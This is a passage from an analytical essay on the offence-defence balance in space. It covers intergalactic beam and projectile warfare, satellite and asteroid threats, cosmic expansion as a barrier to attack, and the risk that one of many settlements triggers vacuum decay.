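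Larger changes help the defender a great deal. At 10 metres a second, each disc is 100 times larger and the attacker needs 150 million years. At 100 metres a second, the discs would cover the whole galaxy, so the attacker might as well burn everything. Burning a disc-shaped galaxy 50,000 light years in radius, seen face-on, would take 13 billion years, about the age of the universe. Even using all its starlight instead of a hundredth, the attacker would need 130 million years. In that time, many habitats would survive by drifting from places not yet burned into places already burned.

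According to the critique, scattered habitats cannot hide because they give off as much waste heat as crowded ones. That is correct about the heat, but scattering can protect habitats without hiding them. An astronomer in Andromeda who sees a habitat's heat learns where it was 2.5 million years ago, which is of little use if the habitat moves at random.

Hiding a defender's most important equipment behind a black hole, another of Millidge's suggestions, would not protect it. He thinks the black hole would swallow any incoming beam, but black holes also bend passing light inwards, as the critique points out. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has 4.3 million times the mass of the Sun. Light that passes it at about four times the Earth-Sun distance bends enough to reach a point 100 Earth-Sun distances directly behind it. An attacker could hit equipment there by aiming slightly to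 one side of the black hole, and a beam wide enough to surround the black hole would be brighter there than in open space.

### What scattering costs

Taking a star apart is slow. Lifting the Sun's gas out of its own gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years, though fusion reactors burning some of the gas could speed up the work. Because a beam gives no warning, the defender would have to start while its neighbour still seemed peaceful, and would be exposed until it finished.

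The habitats would also be far apart. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, treats the galaxy as a disc 1,000 light years thick and calculates that a million civilisations in it would be about 200 light years apart. By the same method, a billion habitats would be about 20 light years apart, so sending a question and receiving the answer would take about 40 years. Millidge thinks this could be the greatest drawback, because the largest and fastest minds would need a lot of computing power in one place.

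Scattering also weakens the defender's ability to attack. A beam of 10³⁵ watts needs the collectors around the stars, so a civilisation that had taken its stars apart would have trouble producing such a beam. A civilisation that kept its stars could fire one but would be an easy target for its neighbour's. If both scattered, neither could threaten the other much with beams, but each would have an incentive to keep some Dyson spheres in case the other had kept some.

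A scattered civilisation would not need to know whether its neighbour was friendly. It would be somewhat closer to Boulding's unconditional viability, but no closer to mutual irrelevance, because it would have rearranged its whole galaxy in response to what the neighbour could do.

### Projectiles that can steer

Millidge's second weapon is the relativistic projectile, an object thrown at a large fraction of the speed of light that does damage with its kinetic energy alone. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT at 0.9 times the speed of light, and 131 megatons at 0.99.

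Projectiles largely avoid the targeting lag because they can carry sensors and engines. Millidge expects them to survey the defender's galaxy during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight and then pick a target. But changing a projectile's sideways speed by 1 kilometre a second moves it only a third of a light year to the side in 100,000 years, so the attacker must launch it in roughly the right direction or launch a great many.

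A defender can see a projectile, unlike a beam, before it arrives. Light that leaves the projectile at distance d takes d/c to reach the defender, where c is the speed of light, and the projectile itself takes d/v at speed v. The defender therefore has a warning time of d/v − d/c.

| Distance at which the defender sees it | Warning at 0.9 of light speed | Warning at 0.99 of light speed |
|---|---|---|
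| 2.5 million light years (at launch) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100,000 light years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 light year | 41 days | 3.7 days |
| 1 light hour | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 36 seconds |

Millidge and Wiblin's warning of about 250,000 years assumes projectiles travelling at 0.9 of light speed. At 0.9999 of light speed, the warning from launch falls to 250 years, while the energy needed per kilogram rises only 54 times. Close to the speed of light, doubling the energy cuts the warning to about a quarter. A richer or more patient attacker could therefore leave the defender much less warning than Millidge and Wiblin assume.

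### Pushing a projectile off course

A defender can use lasers to push a projectile slightly sideways instead of stopping it, so that it misses and flies on into empty space. Millidge and Wiblin both base much of their case on how much less energy it takes to deflect a projectile than to launch one.

The critique replies that nudging a projectile takes a lot of energy. In its example, a defender spots a million-tonne projectile one light hour away, moving at 0.9 of light speed, and has 4,000 seconds to push it 100 kilometres to the side. This requires a sideways speed of 25 metres a second and, by the critique's estimate, about 10²⁰ joules.

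The critique mistakenly gives the defender too much time. The projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cover a light hour, but the defender sees it only after 3,600 of them have passed. A laser beam fired immediately from the target would reach the projectile about 210 seconds before impact. To miss, the projectile would then need a sideways speed of about 475 metres a second. Lasers off to one side would have to deliver about 3 × 10²⁰ joules to give it that speed by light pressure alone.

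But the projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, over 350,000 times as much. Millidge's claim about cost holds even under assumptions less favourable to it than his critic's.

But at such short range, the nudge might not save the target. That much light would vaporise the projectile, and every gram of the vapour would still carry the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT. A defender that sees the same projectile a light year away can avoid this problem. Its laser can reach the projectile three weeks before impact, when a sideways speed of 5 centimetres a second is enough to make it miss. The projectile could easily correct for such a small push, so Millidge would also use the lasers to blind its sensors and wreck its engines.

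Whether the defender would see the projectile in time is much harder to calculate. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers interception extraordinarily difficult, because the projectile is tiny and the attacker may conceal the launch. Millidge expects detection to favour the defender, because nothing natural of that size moves so fast and a galaxy could surround itself with telescopes, radar and thin clouds of dust.

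Gas would also help the defender by heating the projectile, which makes it easier to see. Between galaxies, where there is about one atom per ten million cubic centimetres, collisions with gas would keep the front of a projectile moving at 0.9 of light speed at about 20 degrees above absolute zero. In the Milky Way's disc, which has about one atom per cubic centimetre, the front could reach 900°C. The projectile is therefore easiest to see once it is inside the galaxy. If it is seen 1,000 light years from its target, the defender has about a century of warning.

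Gravitational waves would not reveal projectiles, though the critique suggests them as a detection method that no stealth could defeat. Even from a light year away, the waves from launching the critique's million-tonne projectile would be about a hundred billion times too weak for today's detectors.

### How many projectiles would get through

Neither side would be short of energy, so the energy required does not by itself decide the outcome. Millidge imagines trillions or quintillions of projectiles. A quintillion one-tonne projectiles moving at 0.9 of light speed would carry as much energy as his beam delivers in about 20 minutes. Their total mass would be about a seventieth of the Moon's.

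If the defender has a billion habitats and stops all but one projectile in a million, a trillion get through, or 1,000 for every habitat. If each projectile can move a third of a light year to the side, most will have no habitat within reach, but about 45 could hit each habitat. The defender would need to stop all but about one projectile in a hundred million to keep most of its habitats. It could also build many more habitats, since Millidge's proposal doesn't limit the number to a billion.

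Even if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, that doesn't show that enough habitats would survive. Missile shields face the same problem when a single warhead can destroy a city. A scattered civilisation can survive losses that would ruin a country, though, because each projectile destroys only one habitat.

Millidge's plan is also vulnerable to a combined attack with beams and projectiles. He wants to power the defensive lasers from Dyson spheres, which are the kind of target an enemy beam can hit. The attacker could launch projectiles at 0.9 of light speed 280,000 years before it fired its beams, so that both arrived together and the lasers lost power just as the defender needed them. The defender would have to run many of its lasers from moving habitats instead.

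A defending power would also have to let its regions act alone. Wiblin says the defender has up-to-date information from its own sensors, but news takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* points out that if an object were first seen 1,000 light years out, a command post more than 500 light years from the region under attack could not receive a report and get an order back before the object arrived. Each region would need its own sensors and lasers, and the authority to fire.

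### Invaders that have to stop

Beams and projectiles can destroy a galaxy's settlements, but to take the galaxy an attacker has to send something that can stop there. Millidge considers invasion fleets the least promising of his three weapons, at least until the other two have broken the defence. The fleets must carry fuel for braking, their engines shine towards the defender for thousands of years, and they arrive with no industry to support them.

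Wiblin says a fleet would have to carry about as much fuel again to slow down, but this greatly understates the problem for a fast fleet. If a ship's exhaust leaves at 10% of light speed, stopping each tonne of ship from 90% of light speed takes about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel. Stopping it from 10% of light speed takes less than two tonnes, but the journey lasts 25 million years and the defender could have 22.5 million years of warning.

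The critique objects that ships can brake without fuel by using a magnetic field as a sail that drags against thin gas. That weakens the argument from fuel. Millidge anticipates this objection and argues that the drag would give off radiation in every direction and reveal the fleet. The critique agrees that the sail would be visible.

Small invaders could be much harder to notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers probes of only 10 kilograms. At a tenth of light speed, one has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy. If it shed that energy over 1,000 years of braking, it would give off about 140 kilowatts, roughly the power of a car engine. Millidge's description of an invading ship as a giant beacon doesn't fit such a probe.

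Probes could also build what they needed after arriving. Millidge thinks an attacker's long-term plan would be to land self-replicating machines in damaged parts of the galaxy, where they could multiply and eventually fire beams from close by. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that sending probes to other galaxies would be fairly simple for a civilisation that had spread among the stars, so an attacker could try many times.

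*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers these probes the only weapon that could destroy every settlement in a galaxy, and says the defence against them must be perfect. If the defender has a 99.9999 per cent chance of stopping each of a million probes, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. If each probe then takes 5,000 years to make ten copies, one becomes a hundred billion in 55,000 years, plus travel time between stars.

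A defence has to stop every probe only if those that get through can multiply unnoticed. After 5,000 years there are still only about ten probes, and they have been mining and giving off heat in a galaxy full of sensors. Millidge's defender keeps fleets and lasers inside the galaxy to destroy them. The probes are most dangerous after a bombardment has left large regions unwatched.

The probes might also break down. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that copying errors would build up until self-replicating probes stopped spreading. The effect depends on how many generations the probes need. If 99.9 per cent of copies are exact, 99 per cent of probes are still exact after eleven generations, which is enough to make a hundred billion probes, but only 37 per cent are after 1,000 generations. Damage during the journey may be a bigger problem. *The Physics of Intergalactic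 Force Projection* estimates that radiation would flip every bit of a probe's memory about eight times in 25 million years, so the probe would have to keep repairing itself throughout the journey.

Invading a galaxy whose sensors and lasers still work therefore looks hard. The invaders would arrive in small numbers and without industry, which supports this conclusion more than Millidge's claims about fuel and glare do.

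### Stronger attackers

The critique's most general objection is that Millidge's result is circular because he assumes two equal sides. It isn't quite circular, since the defender could have lost even against an equal attacker. But we can infer little from it about civilisations that arose separately, because they would probably differ a great deal in age and size.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* compares galaxies by their central black holes, which an advanced civilisation might use as power stations. By that measure, the giant galaxy M87, more than 50 million light years away, could be about 1,500 times as powerful as the Milky Way. An attacker with 1,500 times the power of Millidge's beam could burn the whole face of the Milky Way in about nine million years instead of 13 billion, and could send 1,500 times as many projectiles.

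Even a richer attacker cannot shorten the targeting lag or find out where a habitat has gone. It can only compensate by hitting more places. Scattering should therefore protect habitats against an attacker that is somewhat richer, but not against one that is thousands of times richer and willing to keep spending its resources for millions of years.

### Young and unprepared defenders

Every part of the defence Millidge describes takes preparation, and a young civilisation has made none. Humanity lives on a planet whose path is predictable, and Millidge recommends moving some people into habitats away from planets as soon as possible.

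The targeting lag gives even an unprepared civilisation some protection. Light from the first human cities has covered less than 0.5 per cent of the distance to Andromeda. If anyone there fired a beam in response to today's cities, it would arrive about 5 million years from now at the earliest, by which time people may have scattered. Korhonen makes the same point about attackers within the Milky Way, where the lag is centuries or more.

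An attacker could get round the defender's advantage by destroying every planet that showed signs of life before anyone there built a city. Life on Earth has been visible for hundreds of millions of years, and Millidge and Wiblin take its survival as evidence that no such attacker lives nearby. This is fairly good evidence about civilisations that have long been close enough to see the Earth, but it is no evidence about one that arose recently. An attacker could also avoid fighting by reaching a galaxy before anyone else had settled it.

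### Attackers that do not mind the cost

Defenders might also hope to deter an attack. Korhonen argues that an attacker can escape punishment only if it finds all the important targets, hits them, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and provokes no other civilisation. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of failing at least one is 18.5 per cent. A few survivors could be enough to restore the victim's ability to strike back. Korhonen says 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1 per cent a year. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short on the timescale of a war between galaxies.

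The essay *Colder Wars* argues instead that mutual assured destruction will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Its case is strongest for civilisations on one or two planets, where a single strike might leave no survivors. A first strike against billions of scattered habitats could not remove the danger of retaliation, and it would reveal the attacker's intentions to anyone watching.

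Neither the threat of retaliation nor the resources needed for an attack would deter a civilisation that cares only about the harm it does. Millidge accepts that such a civilisation could use a small but significant share of its energy to besiege its neighbour indefinitely. Even if the defender was never conquered, it would lose some habitats and could never safely build around a star again.

Wiblin suggests that an attacker with a specific aim, such as stopping a practice it finds abhorrent, could probably achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating or trading than by fighting. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a reply to each offer would take five million years to arrive.

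## How the defender's advantage changes with distance in space

Governments already compete in Earth orbit, and people may settle other planets and star systems long before anyone could fight Andromeda. At these shorter distances, an attacker has much more recent information about its target. The table gives a beam's targeting lag, 2d/c. The last column shows how far a target would be from its expected position if it changed its speed by 1 metre per second just after the attacker's last view of it.

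| Attacker and target | Distance | Targeting lag | Distance from expected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two satellites in low orbit | 1,000 km | 0.007 seconds | 7 millimetres |
| The ground and a satellite in geostationary orbit | 36,000 km | 0.24 seconds | 24 centimetres |
| Earth and Mars at their closest | 55 million km | 6 minutes | 370 metres |
| Earth and Mars at their farthest | 400 million km | 44 minutes | 2.7 km |
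| The Sun and Proxima Centauri, the next nearest star | 4.2 light years | 8.5 years | 270,000 km |

### Earth orbit

A satellite cannot dodge a beam that arrives in a few thousandths of a second, and it has trouble escaping slower weapons too. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, explains why most strategists think attackers have the advantage in orbit. A satellite follows a predictable path, and Townsend says it always costs more than the weapon used against it. Every kilogram of protection leaves less mass for the equipment the satellite needs to do its job. If it moves to escape, it leaves the orbit in which it was useful, so an attacker can put it out of action just by threatening it.

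Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that the attacker's advantage is large and growing. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to shoot down one of its own failed satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. GPS needs at least 24 satellites, which would cost about $11.9 billion if all were the latest model. In one experiment, a $420 radio stopped a nearby drone from using GPS. Goodman estimates that jamming GPS at militarily useful ranges costs tens of thousands of dollars.

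These examples exaggerate the advantage. A jammer blocks GPS in one area and leaves the satellites working everywhere else. Both also compare the cost of a weapon with the value of its target, not with the cost of stopping the attack or keeping the service running.

Goodman also argues that states can put weapons into orbit faster, because the price of a heavy launch to low orbit fell from $11,600 a kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, and that better tracking leaves satellites fewer places to hide. Cheap launches also let a defender replace lost satellites, but Goodman points out that rivals cannot be sure the defender will use the launches only for that. Repair satellites raise the same suspicion. In 2021 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way, and American commanders saw SJ-21 as a possible weapon.

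Townsend agrees that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend, but thinks it is a misperception that attackers have a general advantage. Armies need the information that satellites carry or collect, and if they lose one satellite they can often get it from another. By the end of 2019 there were more than 2,200 active satellites, up from about 500 in 2008. Many belong to companies with customers in several countries, so an attack on them might bring neutral states into the war. Townsend concludes that the balance is roughly neutral for a whole constellation, depending on its size, and slightly favours the defender when a country's overall access to space is at stake.

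Very large constellations strengthen this argument. Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, estimates that each satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network cost $1.84 million to build and launch, while a missile like the one used in 2008 costs about $9.5 million, or about five times as much. Starlink had 3,271 satellites at the time, so shooting them all down would have taken about $31 billion in missiles, while replacing them would have cost about $6 billion. SpaceX has launched thousands more since.

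But an attacker can disable many satellites at once. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Van Son leaves out cyberattacks, although one cut off many Ukrainian users of another satellite network on the morning of Russia's invasion in 2022. A thousand satellites that run the same software may share a flaw that a single cyberattack could exploit.

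Some satellites also have no substitutes. Governments have only a handful that warn of missile launches. Townsend thinks their link to nuclear weapons is their best protection, because an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war. These satellites therefore depend on deterrence. Even accidental damage from debris could cause a crisis, since the owner might not be able to tell what had happened.

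*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that defenders in orbit lack the benefits they have on the ground, such as concealment, fortifications and nearby supplies. It therefore recommends defending by counterattacking at once. If rivals followed this advice, each would need weapons that the others could easily mistake for preparations for a first strike.

Even on Townsend's view, the defender has only a slight advantage, which depends on access to neutral companies' satellites. That is far from defence dominance, so countries with satellites in orbit will have to keep watching one another.

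### Planets and asteroids

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would bring war. Settlements on different worlds would have no common government, and their weapons would be very powerful compared with the small areas where people lived. He describes the result, in a phrase quoted by Rendall, as "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs".

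Rendall replies that bombs don't matter if nobody can deliver them, and matter less if delivery is slow enough for the target to prepare. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg likewise says that a missile would take months to reach people on Mars, who could use the time to move. But this protection depends on the missile's speed, as safety in Boulding's model depends on the cost of transport. A missile travelling at 100 kilometres a second could reach Mars at its closest in just over six days, and one travelling at 1,000 kilometres a second could do so in about 15 hours.

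Deudney also warns that laser beams could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. When Mars is closest, a laser a kilometre wide could focus green light into a spot 55 metres wide there. A beam of 2.4 gigawatts, about the electrical output of two large nuclear reactors, would make that spot hot enough to melt steel.

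An attacker would know exactly where a domed town on Mars would be, because planets follow predictable paths. But a ship that had changed its speed by 1 metre a second could be anywhere in a disc 370 metres in radius, so the attacker would have to burn an area about 180 times that of the spot to be sure of hitting it. Sandberg makes the same distinction for fast projectiles, which would be devastating against a planet but could miss an orbiting habitat that had moved 100 metres.

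Deudney also worries about asteroids. As *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* explains, anyone who can push a small solar system body (SSSB), such as an asteroid, away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Some people called this possible weapon "Ivan's Hammer" during the Cold War, and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the worry in the 1990s. An attacker would have plenty of asteroids to choose from. If we ignore gravity, asteroids pass closer than the Moon about 3,600 times as often as they hit the Earth.

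An attacker would still have to change an asteroid's speed by about 1.2 metres a second to make it hit the Earth ten years later, if it would otherwise have passed at the Moon's distance. That is roughly 400 times the change that NASA's DART spacecraft made to a 160-metre asteroid in 2022. A defender that discovered the asteroid a year before impact would need a change of only 0.2 metres a second, because it has to shift the asteroid by the Earth's radius rather than the distance to the Moon. Asteroids are therefore poor weapons against a planet that watches the sky and has spacecraft ready. A small settlement without such spacecraft could be unable to stop an asteroid even with years of warning.

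### Would settlements fight?

In 2018 the philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile Torres, made a related argument in the journal *Futures*. As settlers adapted to different worlds, their bodies, values and politics would diverge. No government could keep order across the distances between them, and settlements that could not trust one another would have reasons to strike first. Torres concluded that settling space could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale, and recommended delaying settlement.

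The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković replied in the same journal in 2019. He accepted that planners should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but was largely unpersuaded by Torres's picture of a war of all against all. He argued that settling space is humanity's only long-term option, and feared that arguments like Torres's might delay or prevent it.

Torres is right that distance would make it hard to police other worlds, but Rendall points out that it would also make them hard to invade. He compares this to the time when the Atlantic made war between Europe and the Americas impractical. That protection ended once Europeans had suitable ships, and within a century Spain had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires.

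The danger also depends on where people live. The fears Torres describes make more sense for settlers in a few domes on planets than for people in thousands of moving habitats. Sandberg doesn't think the security dilemma is a reason to stay on one planet forever, but his answer works only for people who can move.

### Between neighbouring stars

Sandberg explains why distance protects a defender in terms of a trade-off between information and energy, in which an attacker that knows less about you needs more energy. An attacker that knows what you believe might persuade you with a letter. One that knows only where you are can fire a laser at you, and one that knows only roughly where you are has to blow up the whole area. This is why he thinks computer viruses and persuasive ideas may be the most dangerous weapons of the future.

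The attacker knows enough to hit a planet even in another solar system. Sandberg calculates that lasers powered by a Dyson sphere could boil planets many light years away. At Proxima Centauri's distance, lasers about three kilometres wide could focus their light on an Earth-sized planet. If they used the Sun's whole output, they could tear the planet apart in about a week.

Ships that move at random are harder to hit. Sandberg says that if the attacker gave up aiming at them and spread its light over the whole solar system, people there would just admire a beautiful bright star. That is true if the beam is as wide as Neptune's orbit, because it would be only 0.4 per cent as strong as sunlight on the Earth. But a beam as wide as the Earth's orbit would be four times as strong as that sunlight and would make the Earth uninhabitable.

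Sandberg's ships would also have to dodge harder than habitats in another galaxy. If a ship had changed its speed by 1 metre a second, an attacker with the power of one star would need 35 seconds to burn through a metre of steel everywhere the ship might be. A change of 100 metres a second would raise the time to four days, and a change of 1 kilometre a second to a little over a year.

The ship would have to change its speed again at least every 8.5 years, before the attacker could see its new course and fire accordingly. With a rocket exhaust of 30 kilometres a second, changing speed by 1 kilometre a second each time for a thousand years would use about 50 times the ship's own mass in propellant. The ship would need to refuel regularly or use another means of propulsion, such as a sail. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, one change of course gives protection for 5 million years. Dodging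 therefore takes much less propellant at greater distances and is also more effective.

If a solar system held many habitats, the attacker might prefer to burn the whole disc inside Neptune's orbit. By the same steel test, this would take about 320 years, or about 320 million years if the habitats were scattered over a disc 1,000 times as wide. The victims would see where the light was coming from as soon as it arrived. Any survivors with similar lasers could fire back at the attacker's Dyson sphere, but a power that counts on this is relying on deterrence.

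The most efficient large structures, such as Dyson spheres, may also be the easiest to hit, because they have to stay around a star. Habitats at Neptune's distance from the Sun are safer, but sunlight there is 900 times weaker than at Earth, so they need 900 times the collector area for the same power. Losing energy this way offsets some of the added safety. If two civilisations start with equal energy and one gives up nine-tenths of it to be safe, the other has ten times as much energy available for an attack.

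Sandberg thinks greater distance does not always bring greater safety. He thinks war becomes harder as people spread out from Earth orbit, but better interstellar travel may later make whole solar systems easy to reach. Across a galaxy, a war might again take too long to organise. He calls this very unclear, because it depends partly on physics that nobody has worked out. He is more confident about the largest scale, where the expansion of space separates everyone.

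### Galaxies that can never reach one another

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains that the accelerating expansion of space separates distant galaxies from one another. Expansion adds to the distance a signal must cover while it travels, so a signal sent to a galaxy that is far enough away never arrives.

Something that leaves here today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. There are about 20 billion of them, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe. On average, about three more galaxies move out of reach every year. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already out of reach. Telescopes still show them because their light left long ago.

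This is the only case in which attack is strictly impossible. More wealth, better engines or new weapons would not help an attacker unless something can travel faster than light. In Boulding's model, a strong enough power could reach any distance, but here every power's strength falls to zero at the same distance, however strong it is at home. Sandberg notes that even vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space, could not reach everywhere.

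Slower weapons have a shorter maximum range. A fleet that maintained a tenth of the speed of light could reach galaxies up to 1.65 billion light years away, which are about a thousandth of the galaxies that light can reach. The expansion of the universe also slows anything that coasts, relative to the galaxies it passes. If a projectile set out at 0.9 of light speed and the distances between galaxies doubled during its flight, it would pass the galaxies at its destination at only 0.72 of light speed, with about a third of its original kinetic energy.

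A civilisation 20 billion light years away can no longer launch an attack that would reach us, but a beam it fired more than about 3 billion years ago could still arrive. We would therefore be completely safe from such a civilisation only once everything it had already sent had arrived or become too weak to do harm.

Retaliation has only half the range of attack. Ord calculates that a traveller at the speed of light could reach a galaxy and return only if that galaxy is now within about 8.25 billion light years. If a power attacked a galaxy 12 billion light years away, its beam would arrive, but the victims' retaliation could never reach the attacker. The attacker would escape punishment, but it would never learn whether the attack had worked. It would also gain nothing at home, so only a power that valued the destruction for its own sake would have a reason to fire.

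### How long separation takes

Gravity holds some galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. Ours is bound to 54 others, including Andromeda, in the Local Group. The two civilisations in Millidge's war would therefore never drift out of each other's reach, and their galaxies would eventually merge.

Other groups of galaxies will separate slowly. Ord calculates that the Local Group will be cut off from all other galaxies in about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe. Earlier estimates range from 100 to 175 billion years. If spacecraft are limited to 2 per cent of the speed of light, the Local Group will be cut off in about 80 billion years.

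A power that wanted to conquer its neighbours would therefore have to do so before cosmic expansion put them out of reach, but it would have little reason to hurry. The volume that light can reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so waiting a million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach. Until expansion separates them, powers in neighbouring groups of galaxies still have to consider what the others might do.

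These dates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant strength. Ord warned that this was not settled, and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, has since found signs that dark energy is weakening. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) finds a 93.8 per cent probability that dark energy has a negative minimum, which would eventually make the universe contract. Galaxies that had been out of reach could then become reachable again. That probability holds only if the paper's model and starting assumptions are right.

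Bamonti (2026) argues in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* that the results do not establish that a changing form of dark energy exists. A different law of gravity could produce the same history of expansion. The limits on travel depend only on how space expands, but nobody can confidently predict that expansion over the next 150 billion years without knowing its cause.

### What complete separation costs

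Galaxies that can no longer attack one another also can't trade, send help or exchange news. Explorers who travel more than about 8.25 billion light years can never return, or get a message home from there. Each group of galaxies would have only its own matter and energy to live on.

Ord also sees advantages in this separation. A disaster in one group of galaxies could not spread to the others, and each group might have more freedom to run its own affairs. But separation would also prevent rescue. Sandberg thinks the best protection against a civilisation's collapse is to have others nearby that can rebuild and resettle its part of space. Groups of galaxies could do this only while they were still close enough to attack one another.

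## Threats, shared dangers and moral concerns that remain

Even if no settlement could conquer another, however close, a physics experiment in one might still destroy all the others. The best-known possible cause is vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of space that Sandberg mentions. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. If something knocked a tiny region into a lower state, that region could grow into a bubble expanding at almost the speed of light. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that the laws of physics would change inside the bubble, and matter as we know it could not exist there. People in its path would get almost no warning, and no known shield could stop it.

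### Small risks in many places

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that dangers like this will almost certainly end any civilisation that spreads across a galaxy. If billions of settlements govern themselves, it takes only one to cause the disaster, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

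If each of N settlements has a chance p of causing the disaster in any year, independently of the others, the chance that everyone survives for T years is (1 − p)ᴺᵀ. If p is one in a trillion, a single settlement has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster over a million years. With 100 billion settlements, the risk is nearly 10 per cent every year, and the chance of disaster passes one half in about seven years. A 90 per cent chance that they all survive for a billion years would require each settlement's yearly risk to be about one in a billion trillion.

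Toby Ord finds this argument more robust than the arguments about wars in space. In a reply to Stone, he weighs it against the protection that extra settlements give one another. In his simple model, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle the lost planets unless every planet fails in the same century.

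| Planets | Risk that all fail separately | Risk that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Almost none | 63% | 63% |

Ord chose the numbers only as an illustration, so six is not a recommendation. But the model shows the limits of Sandberg's advice to keep other civilisations nearby as backups. Backups help against asteroids and local wars, but they also raise the risk of disasters that would destroy the backups too.

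### Whether such dangers exist

Physicists disagree about whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked experts whether our vacuum could decay at all and whether some technology could make it decay. The experts thought it significantly less likely that technology could cause decay than that decay was possible at all. But one was certain that if our vacuum can decay, technology could make it do so, reasoning that advanced enough technology can do anything physics allows.

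That reasoning goes too far. Physics allows a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. Likewise, a lower energy state might exist with no way to reach it.

*Destroying the universe* gives a 90 per cent chance that our vacuum could decay, but only a 25 per cent chance that even a civilisation with a galaxy's resources could trigger the decay. It describes this as very unlikely for a civilisation limited to the resources of the Earth or the solar system.

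The worry is several decades old. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a 2002 guide to research on the far future of the universe, lists an official study of whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, could set off such a disaster. Cosmic rays already collide at higher energies than any collider produces, and the Earth and the stars have survived. This is good evidence that today's experiments are safe, but we can infer little from it about the risks from a civilisation that could concentrate the output of many stars in one place.

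However many settlements there are, the total risk of deliberate vacuum decay cannot exceed the chance that triggering it is physically possible. If that chance is 25 per cent, the risk is at most 25 per cent even with 100 billion settlements, because if decay is impossible, none of them can trigger it.

Stone's list of dangers includes vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone guesses that people have so far thought of fewer than half of the possible dangers. In a later essay, Stone puts the chance that at least one of them is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

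### Agreeing not to take the risk

Nearly everyone would lose from such a disaster, so nearly everyone has a reason to help prevent it. Critics of Stone's essay argue that settling other stars is slow and difficult enough for people to find a solution first, probably with the help of very capable AI. For example, AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from running the forbidden experiments. Advanced civilisations might also come to agree about what is right, and they would only need to agree that nobody should risk destroying everyone else.

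But it is not enough for almost every settlement to keep the agreement. With 100 billion settlements, 100 would break it even if only one in a billion did. Stone therefore wants a system of government that travels with the settlers or ahead of them and that nobody can overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to disaster, see anyone taking one, and have the power to stop them. Stone remarks that some of these requirements basically describe God, and admits that the proposal sounds authoritarian.

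Strong defence makes the agreement harder to enforce. A settlement that can keep out an invading fleet can also keep out inspectors. If its neighbours learn that it is building something that could end the universe, they can only plead with it to stop. Stone sees an advantage in acting early, since people could build the controls into every settlement before it became strong enough to refuse them. Stone would therefore ban interstellar travel until the controls exist.

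Ord suggests less drastic measures. Settlers could agree in advance on a common constitution. Some star systems could hold only machines, or people living in virtual worlds who cannot affect anything outside them, so fewer settlements would be able to cause a disaster. If triggering vacuum decay takes a whole star's energy, limiting how much each settlement may own would have the same effect.

A commenter on Stone's essay argues that by the time the risks add up, probes will be flying apart at close to the speed of light, so no disaster will be able to catch them all. But high speed alone is not enough. Suppose a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and a bubble starts behind it a million years later. If space were not expanding, a bubble growing at the speed of light would overtake the probe after another 99 million years.

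Cosmic expansion could save some settlers. Those who travelled at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy now more than about 8.25 billion light years away would be safe from any bubble that started at home after they arrived, but they would still be in danger from their new neighbours.

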